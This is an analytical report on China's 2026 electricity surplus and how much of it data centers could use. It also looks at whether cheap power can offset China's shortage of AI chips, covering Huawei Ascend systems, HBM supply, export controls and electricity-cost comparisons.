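China had 4,160 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of October 2026, including 1,330 of solar and 710 of wind, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). The Chinese government recorded the highest demand so far, 1,557 gigawatts, on August 7. Capacity was therefore about 2.7 times peak demand, which looks like a large reserve.

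On a calm summer evening, much of that reserve is unavailable. Solar produces nothing after dark, and wind may produce very little. That leaves 2,120 gigawatts of coal, gas, hydro, nuclear and smaller sources, some of which will be under repair or short of water or fuel. The table uses assumed availability figures to show how much capacity would be spare if evening demand matched the August record.

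| Share of other plants available | Wind output | Total available (GW) | Margin above 1,557 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 1,873 | 316 GW (20%) |
| 80% | 10% | 1,767 | 210 GW (13%) |
| 75% | 5% | 1,626 | 69 GW (4%) |

The apparent surplus of 2,600 gigawatts shrinks to between 69 and 316 gigawatts, and an evening with moderately bad conditions uses up most of that. Batteries and paid demand reductions would add to these margins.

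The same problem affects the figures for new construction. China added 543 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, more than any other country has built in a year. According to PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* (2026), 315 gigawatts of that was solar and 119 was wind. The remaining 20%, about 109 gigawatts, came from other sources.

New wind and solar plants still add a lot of energy. China's existing plants ran at about 16% of their capacity on average in 2025, judging by their share of generation. At that rate, the 434 gigawatts of capacity added that year would produce about 71 gigawatts on average.

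They do much less for the evening peak. In February 2026 the China Electricity Council, the industry's main association, expected more than 400 gigawatts of new capacity that year to provide only about 100 gigawatts of effective capacity, which grid operators can rely on. *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (Liao, 2026) reports that the council expected peak demand to grow by about the same amount. On that forecast, a record building program would leave the usable surplus roughly unchanged.

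Demand was lower than expected. The August peak was only 49 gigawatts above the previous year's, according to Chinese government media, partly because eastern and central China had a cooler summer. Construction was also behind, with 250 gigawatts added in the first nine months. The usable surplus probably grew a little in 2026, partly because of the mild weather.

### Idle coal plants

Coal plants made up 31.5% of China's installed capacity in mid-2026 and produced 49.7% of its electricity in the first half of the year, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). The country had 4,040 gigawatts of capacity at the time and used 5.1 trillion kWh over those six months. If generation roughly equaled consumption, coal's average output was

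5.1 trillion kWh × 49.7% ÷ 4,344 h ≈ 583 GW.

China's coal plants had about 1,273 gigawatts of capacity and ran at 46% of it on average, leaving about 690 gigawatts idle. Some of the idle capacity was under repair, and some plants have to match their output to the heating needs of nearby cities. Even so, coal is by far the country's largest reserve of generating capacity that can run at night.

Much of the surplus disappears at the summer peak. In July 2026 Liu Mingyang, a National Energy Administration official, said that all the coal, gas and hydro plants that could run were running, according to the Chinese government's *Science and Technology Daily*. A new data center can therefore use idle coal plants for most of the year, but in the few hundred hours when supply is tightest, it needs either new capacity or other users to cut their consumption.

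### How much electricity data centers use

Estimates for 2025 differ widely, partly because they count different things. The narrowest figure comes from official monthly statistics on "internet data services". According to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026), these services used 49.4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier. *今年前10个月全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (Wang Yueyang, 2026) gives 89.2 billion kWh for the first ten months, up 40.8%, which implies about 63 billion in the same months of 2025. The category probably leaves out many data centers that banks, manufacturers and telecommunications companies run for themselves.

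Analysts at the energy research firm Rystad tried to count all data centers in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026). They estimate that data centers used about 124 billion kWh in 2025, or 1.2% of electricity demand. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, expects consumption to "nearly quadruple" to 774 billion kWh by 2030, which implies a starting point of about 200 billion kWh. A middle estimate for 2025 is 170 billion kWh.

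Different average loads explain some of the difference. Goldman Sachs expected China to have 30 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025, close to Rystad's 32. Thirty gigawatts running at full load all year would use 263 billion kWh, so the estimate of 170 billion kWh implies an average load of about 65%. Rystad's numbers imply about 45%. Nobody has a reliable national measurement of average load.

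The forecasts for 2030 are even further apart.

| Source | 2025 (billion kWh) | 2030 (billion kWh) | Share of China's demand in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rystad | About 124 | 289 | 2.3% |
| Wood Mackenzie | About 200 | 774 | 6% |
| National Energy Administration | Not given | 800 | About 6% |
| BloombergNEF | Not given | Not given | 2% |

The official forecast, given at an October 2026 Chinese government briefing, is that computing will add more than 100 billion kWh a year. The BloombergNEF figure appears in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Rystad's forecast is low partly because it is based on projects that companies have already announced, and Rystad expects more. Energy officials have a reason to plan for the high end, since too small a grid would cause shortages.

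Starting from 170 billion kWh, Wood Mackenzie's forecast would add

(774 − 170) billion kWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 69 GW

of average load by 2030. Rystad's would add about 19 gigawatts.

Reaching 774 billion would take growth of about 35% a year. Internet data services grew faster than that in the first half of 2026, but their growth had slowed to 35.4% by September (Liao, 2026, *前三季度：全社会用电量同比增长3.9%*). The high forecast is plausible, but it requires growth to continue at September's rate for more than four years, from a much larger base each year.

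Liao also reports that data services and electric vehicle charging accounted for 79.4% of the growth in China's electricity use that September. Most of this was vehicle charging. Data services alone accounted for about a quarter of the growth, but total demand grew by only 1.2% that month.

Data centers will also have to share new supply with factories, vehicles, air conditioners and other users. The National Energy Administration expects China's total electricity use to grow by about 600 billion kWh a year until 2030, according to a headline on National Business Daily's *"十五五"全国算力用电量预计年均新增1000亿千瓦时以上* (2026). That adds up to 3 trillion kWh over five years, and even under the high forecast data centers would take only about a fifth of it.

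### Goldman Sachs's 400 gigawatts

The best-known estimate of China's surplus comes from a November 2025 research note by Goldman Sachs analysts Hongcen Wei, Daan Struyven and Samantha Dart. They forecast that China would have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centers would need. Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025) quotes them as expecting this to meet growing demand from data centers and other industries.

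Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (2025) describes the figure as "effective" reserve capacity, equal to 25% of peak demand, and attributes it to China's large investments in renewables, coal, nuclear and other power in recent years. Unlike a simple count of power plants, effective capacity gives little weight to plants that are unlikely to be running when demand is highest. Neither article reports how much weight Goldman gave each type of plant. As the evening example shows, small changes in such assumptions can shift the result by 200 gigawatts.

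Data centers couldn't safely use all 400 gigawatts. Grids usually aim for a reserve of at least 15%, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026), to cover breakdowns and unusual weather. If China kept that much, the usable part would be

(25% − 15%) × 1,600 GW = 160 GW.

Goldman's two figures imply a peak demand of 1,600 gigawatts in 2030, since 400 is 25% of 1,600. This looks much too low. China's peak demand reached 1,557 gigawatts in 2026, and the National Energy Administration thought a severe heat wave could push it to about 1,600 that summer.

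Official forecasts imply a much higher peak by 2030. If 800 billion kWh is 6% of demand that year, total demand will be about 13.3 trillion kWh, an average of 1,520 gigawatts. In 2026 the peak was about 1.26 times the average, and the same ratio would put the 2030 peak at around 1,900 gigawatts. Rystad forecasts slower growth, which would put the peak at around 1,800 gigawatts.

Goldman's figures imply 2,000 gigawatts of effective supply. That would leave 100–200 gigawatts above a peak of 1,800–1,900 gigawatts, less than the normal 15% reserve. This test is somewhat harsh, because generators would build more if they saw demand growing faster. But in that case, the 400 gigawatts would depend on plants that nobody had planned when Goldman made its forecast, rather than on a surplus China already has.

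The comparison with the world's data centers is also shaky. Goldman expected them to need about 120 gigawatts in 2030. Wood Mackenzie's figure for China alone, 774 billion kWh, averages 88 gigawatts over a year, nearly three-quarters of Goldman's global figure. If Wood Mackenzie is right, Goldman's figure is probably too low, and "three times the world's needs" overstates China's surplus relative to demand.

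The 69 gigawatts is still manageable. It is less than half of the 160 gigawatts above the normal reserve, and Goldman's forecast of peak demand presumably already includes some data center growth. Supplying the energy is easier still, because the wind and solar plants China added in 2025 alone should produce about 71 gigawatts on average. Supplying all 69 gigawatts from existing coal plants would raise their average use from 46% to about 51%.

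### Where the surplus is

For summer 2026, the National Energy Administration expected a power surplus in the northwest, a balance in the north and northeast, and tight supplies at peak hours in parts of the east, center and south (Lu, 2026, *夏日经济| 7月以来全国用电负荷两度刷新历史纪录，电力保供两手抓*). The China Electricity Council had also expected tight supplies in parts of the southwest.

| Region | Outlook for summer 2026 | National computing hubs |
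|---|---|---|
| Northwest | Surplus | Gansu, Ningxia |
| North | Balanced | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, Inner Mongolia |
| East | Tight in places at peak | Yangtze River Delta |
| South | Tight in places at peak | Greater Bay Area, Guizhou |
| Southwest | Tight in places at peak | Chengdu-Chongqing |

Only two of the eight hubs are in a region where officials expected spare power. Inner Mongolia probably has more spare power than the label "balanced" suggests, because it exports a great deal of electricity. The eastern hubs can import power, and officials expected imports to remove most of the summer shortfalls, but transmission lines have to be available on the evenings when power is short.

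Electricity prices roughly reflect the same divide. *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Henry He, Baidu's chief financial officer, said electricity can cost as little as 5 US cents per kWh in Ningxia and Gansu, compared with 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai. The western figure is consistent with prices at Zhongwei, but the eastern one looks too high for a year-round average, so the real gap is probably smaller.

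A region with surplus generation can still lack grid capacity at a particular site. Wood Mackenzie expects limited grid capacity around the hubs to push some new data centers into other areas with plenty of renewable energy. However, David Fishman of the consultancy Lantau Group told Bloomberg that connecting a data center to the grid is "a non-issue in China". He may well be right about most projects so far, since Chinese grid companies often build substations in advance, but this is less likely to hold when several gigawatt-scale campuses are built in one small city at once.

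Selvaraju and colleagues report that companies have secured about 10 gigawatts of data center projects in Ulanqab. At the 55% average load that Rystad's national forecast implies for 2030, these would use about 48 billion kWh a year. City officials think wind and solar plants on nearby land could produce a little over 30 billion kWh a year. If every data center project went ahead, these plants would cover less than two-thirds of the demand over a year, and much less on a calm night.

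### Evenings, storage and coal

Officials worry more about evenings than about annual totals. Liu Mingyang warned in July that extreme heat without wind, or an evening peak without sun, could make supplies tight in some regions. China had added roughly 400 gigawatts of capacity over the previous year, but only 110 gigawatts came from coal, gas, hydro and other plants that can support the grid at such times.

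One solution is to bring in power from places with different weather. During the August heat wave, Beijing used solar power from Qinghai, in the west, for its midday air conditioning, then switched to wind power from Heilongjiang, in the far northeast, for the evening peak. The evening supply is available only when the wind is blowing in Heilongjiang.

Storage can move midday solar power to the evening. In Shandong, on the east coast, officials called on 172 storage stations during the August peak. Together, the stations could deliver an average of 7 million kWh in an hour. That is a large contribution to a peak lasting two or three hours, but a data center runs all night. A gigawatt campus needs 14 million kWh for 14 hours without sun, as much as all 172 stations would release in two hours at that rate.

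The new batteries in Lu's article are also designed for short peaks. One in Hefei can deliver 100 megawatts for about two hours, and one in Leshan, Sichuan, can deliver the same power for four. The campus would need about 70 batteries like Hefei's, or 35 like Leshan's, to get through one windless night.

China also has more than 90 gigawatts of demand that users can cut when asked, according to the China Electricity Council. This is more than the 69 gigawatts that data centers might add by 2030, but it helps most with short peaks, because few factories will shut down for a week to free up power for data centers.

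Coal therefore remains the main backup for long calm periods. Selvaraju and colleagues write that Chinese data center operators rely mainly on the public grid, where coal provides a steady supply. Fishman told Fortune in 2025 that if AI demand outgrew renewable construction, China could use idle coal plants while it built more renewables, which he called "not preferable" but "doable".

China could also supply the fuel. Producing an extra 604 billion kWh a year entirely from coal would take about 180 million tonnes of coal equivalent, or roughly 250 million tonnes of ordinary Chinese coal. That is about 5% of the 4.83 billion tonnes that China's larger mines produced in 2025. In July 2026 power plants had more than 30 days of coal in stock, so a repeat of the 2021 fuel shortage looked unlikely that summer.

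The conflict with the government's own climate policy is harder to resolve. Data centers in the hubs can use certificates to meet their 80% green power target on paper, but the coal burned to run their servers at night still adds to China's emissions.

### Is the surplus real?

Fishman makes the most confident case for a large surplus. In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg 2025), he says that China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80–100%, and that the country treats data centers as a way to "soak up oversupply". If anything, his range is too low for installed capacity, since the margin was about 167% in 2026. But that margin counts solar panels, which produce nothing in the evening, so Goldman's 25% is the better guide to how many data centers the grid could support.

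The power system's recent behavior is stronger evidence of a surplus. China's power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Part of the fall comes from adding solar plants, which always run for fewer hours, but demand also grew much more slowly than capacity. Annual contract prices fell by about 0.07 yuan per kWh in Jiangsu and Zhejiang in 2026, according to the brokerage Kaiyuan Securities. Both provinces are large power users on the east coast, so cheap power extends beyond the deserts. Officials also reported ample supplies across the country in a summer when demand set four new records.

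Kaiyuan's analysts nevertheless expect that China will have plenty of electricity over each year to 2030 but could run short at peak hours. The rating agency China Lianhe's *2026年电力行业分析* (2026) describes even 2026 as a year of tight balance. Chinese government media reported in October that the China Electricity Council expected comfortable power supplies over the winter, but warned of local shortages at peak hours if a widespread cold spell or fuel shortage struck.

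In *2026年及"十五五"全国电力供需形势分析展望*, Ji, Duan and colleagues (2026) expect supply to be "loose in the early stage and tight in the later stage" of the 2026–2030 plan. They work at State Grid's research institute, so they have good data, but their employer earns returns on new grid investment. Their forecast is still consistent with the official plan. Yew and Wen report that China aims to add 1,500 gigawatts by 2030, about a third of it from non-renewable sources. At 85% availability, those 500 gigawatts would provide about 425 at the evening peak. If the peak rises from about 1,510 gigawatts in 2025 to 1,900 in 2030, the increase of about 390 gigawatts would use nearly all of that.

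The surplus is therefore real but probably temporary, and it is much smaller than the headline figures when supply is tightest. China can very likely supply the 69 gigawatts of extra data center load in the high forecast if it keeps building power plants that can run in the evening, or if data centers cut their use during the few hundred tightest hours. Developers of a one-gigawatt campus should worry far more about the nearest substation and the next windless week in Ningxia or Inner Mongolia than about the national total.

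## How far abundant electricity can make up for scarce AI chips

AI data centers need AI chips as well as electricity, and the United States restricts China's access to the best chips. Some Chinese experts think cheap power can make up for this. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Lin Boqiang, head of an energy policy institute at Xiamen University, sees China's ability to build cheap power infrastructure quickly as a possible way around the restrictions.

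### The chip-or-power model

A data center's usable computing capacity is the smaller of two limits:

chip limit = N × c

power limit = P ÷ (PUE × w) × c

N is the number of accelerators installed, and c is the computing speed of each one in H100-equivalents. P is the site's dependable power, and w is the power each accelerator draws, including its share of server and network power. PUE accounts for cooling and other overhead.

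Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of Huawei's campus in Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents and the power draw of its computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At a PUE of 1.2, the whole campus needs 204 megawatts.

| Power supply | What the power could run | What the chips can do | Usable capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 40,000 | 81,000 | 40,000 |
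| 150 MW | 60,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 |
| 204 MW | 81,000 | 81,000 | 81,000 |
| 1,000 MW | 397,000 | 81,000 | 81,000 |

Each extra megawatt runs about 400 more H100-equivalents until the campus reaches 204 megawatts, at which point every chip is running. Officials could raise the supply to a gigawatt, but that would add no computing without more accelerators.

The same reasoning applies to the whole country. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei will make in 2026 equal about 880,000 H100s. At Horinger's ratio, running all of them would take

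880,000 × 2.1 kW × 1.2 ≈ 2.2 GW.

The chips Huawei can make would need about 3% of the 71 gigawatts that China's wind and solar plants added in 2025 should generate on average, so the country as a whole could power many times more chips than that.

The model treats a chip as either running or not. In practice, chips working on a large job spend much of their time waiting for data, so two data centers with the same usable capacity can do very different amounts of work.

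### Using more power to run weaker chips

A company that can't buy the best accelerators can link a larger number of weaker ones and pay for the extra electricity. Huawei did this in 2025 with the CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks. Its closest competitor was Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 chips in one rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
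| Speed in 16-bit calculations | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Speed per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Speed per kilowatt | 0.54 petaflops | 1.24 petaflops |

Most of these figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The article wrongly reports that Huawei's system has "166% higher" performance than Nvidia's. Huawei's 300 petaflops is about 167% of Nvidia's 180, so its system is about 67% faster. The article's claim that Nvidia's system is 2.3 times as power efficient fits the figures. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the efficiency gap at 2.6 times.

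To match one Nvidia rack, Huawei would need about 230 chips and 335 kilowatts, 190 kilowatts more than the Nvidia rack uses. At 5 US cents per kWh, the extra power would cost about $83,000 a year. That is much less than the chips cost, since 72 of Nvidia's newer B300s come to nearly $3 million at Epoch AI's price of roughly $40,000 each.

Finding 158 more chips is harder than powering them. In the model, cheap power lets a buyer tolerate a high power draw (w), but low performance per chip (c) still requires more chips (N). The strategy works best for a country with plenty of both power and mediocre chips, but China is short of even mediocre chips.

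### The best Chinese systems of 2026

Huawei has since taken the same approach much further with its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips and is due to ship in the last quarter of 2026. Huawei showed it at a Shanghai conference in July, where Sugon presented a 100,000-chip cluster, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

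An Ascend 950 can perform 2 petaflops of 4-bit calculations, a low-precision type that suits running trained models, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. A full SuperPoD would therefore reach about 16.4 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), roughly as much as 17 Nvidia racks with a total of 1,200 B300s, but it needs nearly seven times as many chips.

Huawei plans to release two more chips in 2027, the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). A SuperPoD with 15,488 chips should follow late that year. Epoch AI nevertheless expects Nvidia's lead in speed per chip to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, because Nvidia is improving its chips faster. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

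Huawei is more competitive in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The Ascend 950DT reads 4 terabytes per second and the B300 reads 8. If the 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating its answer, because the chip must read the model's parameters repeatedly. Combining weak chips with cheap power therefore works better for that part of inference than one would expect from the chips' raw speeds.

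Newer Chinese chips won't necessarily use less power for the same work. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028, Horinger's computing equipment will draw 351 megawatts and provide 141,000 H100-equivalents. Its power draw would more than double, while its computing capacity would grow by only about three-quarters.

### Why Huawei can't simply make more chips

Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, to make its processors. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC is also slower, taking around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at the Taiwanese company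 TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Memory is an even tighter limit. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck. According to The Decoder's summary of that analysis, *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, SMIC was aiming to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month by 2027, and even part of that capacity would be enough for millions of Ascend chips a year.

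The estimated mix of Huawei's 2026 production shows how scarce Chinese HBM is.

| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI estimated this mix by modeling each source of memory separately. Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

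Huawei works around the shortage with the 950PR, which handles the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's request. That stage takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory bandwidth, so the chip can use cheaper memory and Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT.

#### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2026 differ by about a factor of two. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that JP Morgan had earlier expected Huawei to get 800,000–850,000 processor dies (single pieces of silicon) from Chinese factories, counted in units of 700 square millimeters. An Ascend 950 uses about 800 square millimeters, so that is enough for 700,000–740,000 of them. Part of the difference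 is due to the bank counting only Chinese-made dies.

Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make accelerators. Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei that year is 800,000, about half of that total.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. Even the higher 2026 estimate for Huawei, 880,000, would be less than 4% of that, or 6% at the most favorable end of the uncertainty range.

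Chinese memory production should grow quickly. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could go from 30,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. But Mujtaba reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT had delayed its HBM3, a fairly recent generation of the memory, to the second half of 2026.

| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia's output in 2028 |
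|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% |

Epoch AI considers the smuggling scenario implausible, since the memory alone would cost more than $40 billion. In the 2030 scenario, 18 million H100-equivalents would need 45–78 gigawatts at 2.1–3.6 kilowatts each, the range implied by Horinger's current and planned buildings. China's power supply would start to be a serious national limit only at around that level of chip production.

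Huawei's decisions suggest that chips are scarcer than electricity for now. It has shelved plans to sell AI chips globally because it can't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). An analyst at the research firm Bernstein told Reuters that the supply of less powerful Chinese inference chips would exceed demand by 2028. That could still happen, but it wouldn't end the shortage of chips for training.

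### Networks and software

A SuperPoD's chips are only useful together if they can exchange data quickly. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this with 8,192 chips, so it connects them in levels. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Nearby chips have fast connections, but data crossing the whole system shares links that can become congested.

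How much this matters depends on the job. Many recent models are split into a large number of parts, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips gives the model more memory, and most messages between chips are tiny, which suits Huawei's design. A job that constantly sends large amounts of data across the whole system would run much worse, but Huawei doesn't publish the network measurements needed to tell how much worse.

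Software affects how much of a chip's theoretical speed a developer can use. Suppose a training run gets 40% of the theoretical speed from Nvidia's chips but only 20% from Huawei's. Huawei's customer would then need twice as many chips as the difference in theoretical speed alone would require. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, software for Chinese chips is unstable, badly documented and full of bugs.

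More electricity would not have helped DeepSeek when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

The software is probably improving. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can now handle a very large training run. Scarcity also gives Chinese companies a strong reason to find and report problems, which helps Huawei fix them.

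### Imports and export controls

The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Chinese companies could not order any for several more months, and then only certain institutions could buy them for certain uses.

American agencies must also refuse any Chinese order that would take chips away from American customers. How they apply this rule will determine how many chips China can buy, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A strict reading could block most sales, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects demand for the company's newest chips to exceed supply through 2027. Permission to export has not yet led to large sales. Huang said in 2026 that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen to zero.

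Looser American export controls would quickly ease China's chip shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so these chips would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate. They would need around 6.5 gigawatts at the Ulanqab campus's ratio of power to chips, which China could probably supply. How much China's AI companies can benefit from its spare power therefore depends largely on American export policy.

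Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. American rules generally allow this, with some restrictions on who uses the chips and for what. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its smuggling estimates. Rented chips run on the host country's electricity, so China's generation surplus doesn't help.

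### What 2,185 exaflops means

The industry ministry announced in July 2026 that China's AI computing capacity had reached 2,185 exaflops by the end of June. A Chinese government report of the announcement labels the figure "FP16", which means that it counts 16-bit calculations. An H100 can perform about 0.99 petaflops of these, so

2,185,000 petaflops ÷ 0.99 petaflops ≈ 2.2 million H100s.

Officials didn't specify in the announcement which chip speed they counted. Chipmakers often advertise, alongside the standard speed, a doubled one that applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero and the chip can skip them. If officials counted the doubled speed, the total would equal only 1.1 million H100s.

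The higher conversion fits independent estimates better. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million. The official figure for that date, also in 16-bit calculations, was 1,590 exaflops. That converts to 1.6 million H100s at the normal speed and 0.8 million at the doubled speed.

Official figures also differ. Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, put the June total at 2,400 exaflops, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). That is 10% more than the industry ministry's figure for the same date. Hu also said nearly 90% of the capacity was in the eight hubs, three of which are in the east.

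The ministry's figure was 177% higher than a year earlier, so the total in June 2025 was about 789 exaflops. If the two official series are comparable, the total then roughly doubled in six months. The increase of 800 exaflops equals the computing power of about a million Ascend 910Cs, more than Huawei made in the whole year. Other Chinese chips and imports could account for the rest, but officials may also have started counting data centers they had missed before.

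The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares an older version of the figure, 1,882 exaflops, with China's total in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The ranking measures 64-bit calculations, which take far more work than 16-bit ones, and it includes only machines whose owners choose to submit results. The gap is therefore poor evidence of a hidden reserve of computing power.

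A single project also cannot use all of this capacity. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) reports that China has 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each. The rest of the capacity is in smaller sites.

#### China's share of the world total

Estimates of China's share of global AI computing power range from about 5% to 12%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Another Epoch AI estimate, based on trade and production data, is that China has about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about an eighth, including smuggled chips and access to foreign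 clouds.

China's official total for computing capacity grew 177% in a year, to 2.8 times its earlier level, but the rest of the world is growing at least as fast. Global AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

Individual sites and companies show the same gap. Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). That implies Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than half the official total for all of China. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

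### What cheap power saves

An Ascend 910C in a CloudMatrix draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the system. If it runs all year, paying 5 cents per kWh instead of 10 saves

1.5 kW × 8,760 h × $0.05/kWh = $657.

At a PUE of 1.2, the saving rises to $788 a year. Over five years that comes to nearly $4,000, or about a fifth of the price of a $20,000 chip. Huawei's chips may be cheaper. The company expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, or only $8,000 for each of 1.5 million chips, although some of those chips probably go to its own data centers and bring in no sales revenue. The saving from cheap power is substantial compared with the price of the chip alone.

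But a data center's costs also include servers, networks, cooling and buildings. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or $1.28 billion a year spread over an assumed five years. That may be too high, because Epoch AI's cost per watt is almost the same for Horinger as for Ulanqab and so may not reflect how cheap Huawei's chips are. The table therefore includes a case with half the capital cost.

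| Case | Electricity per year | Capital cost per year | Electricity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents per kWh | $89 million | $1,280 million | 7% |
| 10 cents per kWh | $179 million | $1,280 million | 12% |
| 5 cents per kWh, half the capital cost | $89 million | $640 million | 12% |

Electricity can be a small share of a data center's total costs and still make up 60–70% of its operating costs, as is commonly claimed, because operating costs include power, staff and repairs but exclude the purchase of chips and buildings. If Horinger's $89 million electricity bill were 65% of its operating costs, those costs would total $137 million a year, about a tenth of the campus's total annual costs. Electricity would then be 6% of the total. The 60–70% claim makes most sense for a landlord that provides the building and power while its customers buy the chips.

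Cheap electricity also has to pay for the inefficiency of Chinese chips. The result depends heavily on which price comparison is right.

| Price comparison | Electricity cost of the same work on a CloudMatrix, compared with Nvidia's rack in the United States |
|---|---|
| One-third of the American price | 23% lower |
| Half the American price | 15% higher |
| 30% below the American price | 61% higher |

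The one-third figure is a Washington Post calculation, cited by Zheng, that puts the price for Chinese data centers at about 3 cents per kWh. That is close to what they would pay under Inner Mongolia's half-price subsidy for Chinese chips. The 30% figure, from Bank of America analysts cited by Reuters, covers industrial users in general. At ordinary prices, then, China's cheaper power at best roughly offsets the cost of the extra electricity its 2025 chips use.

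Nvidia claims that its next generation of chips, Rubin, does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. If so, a CloudMatrix would need about 12 times as much power as a Rubin system for the same work, and its electricity would cost four times as much even at a third of the American price.

Getting power early is worth much more than getting it cheaply. If a company bought everything for a campus like Horinger and then waited a year for a grid connection, it would lose about $1.28 billion worth of its equipment's useful life, or 14 times the campus's annual electricity bill.

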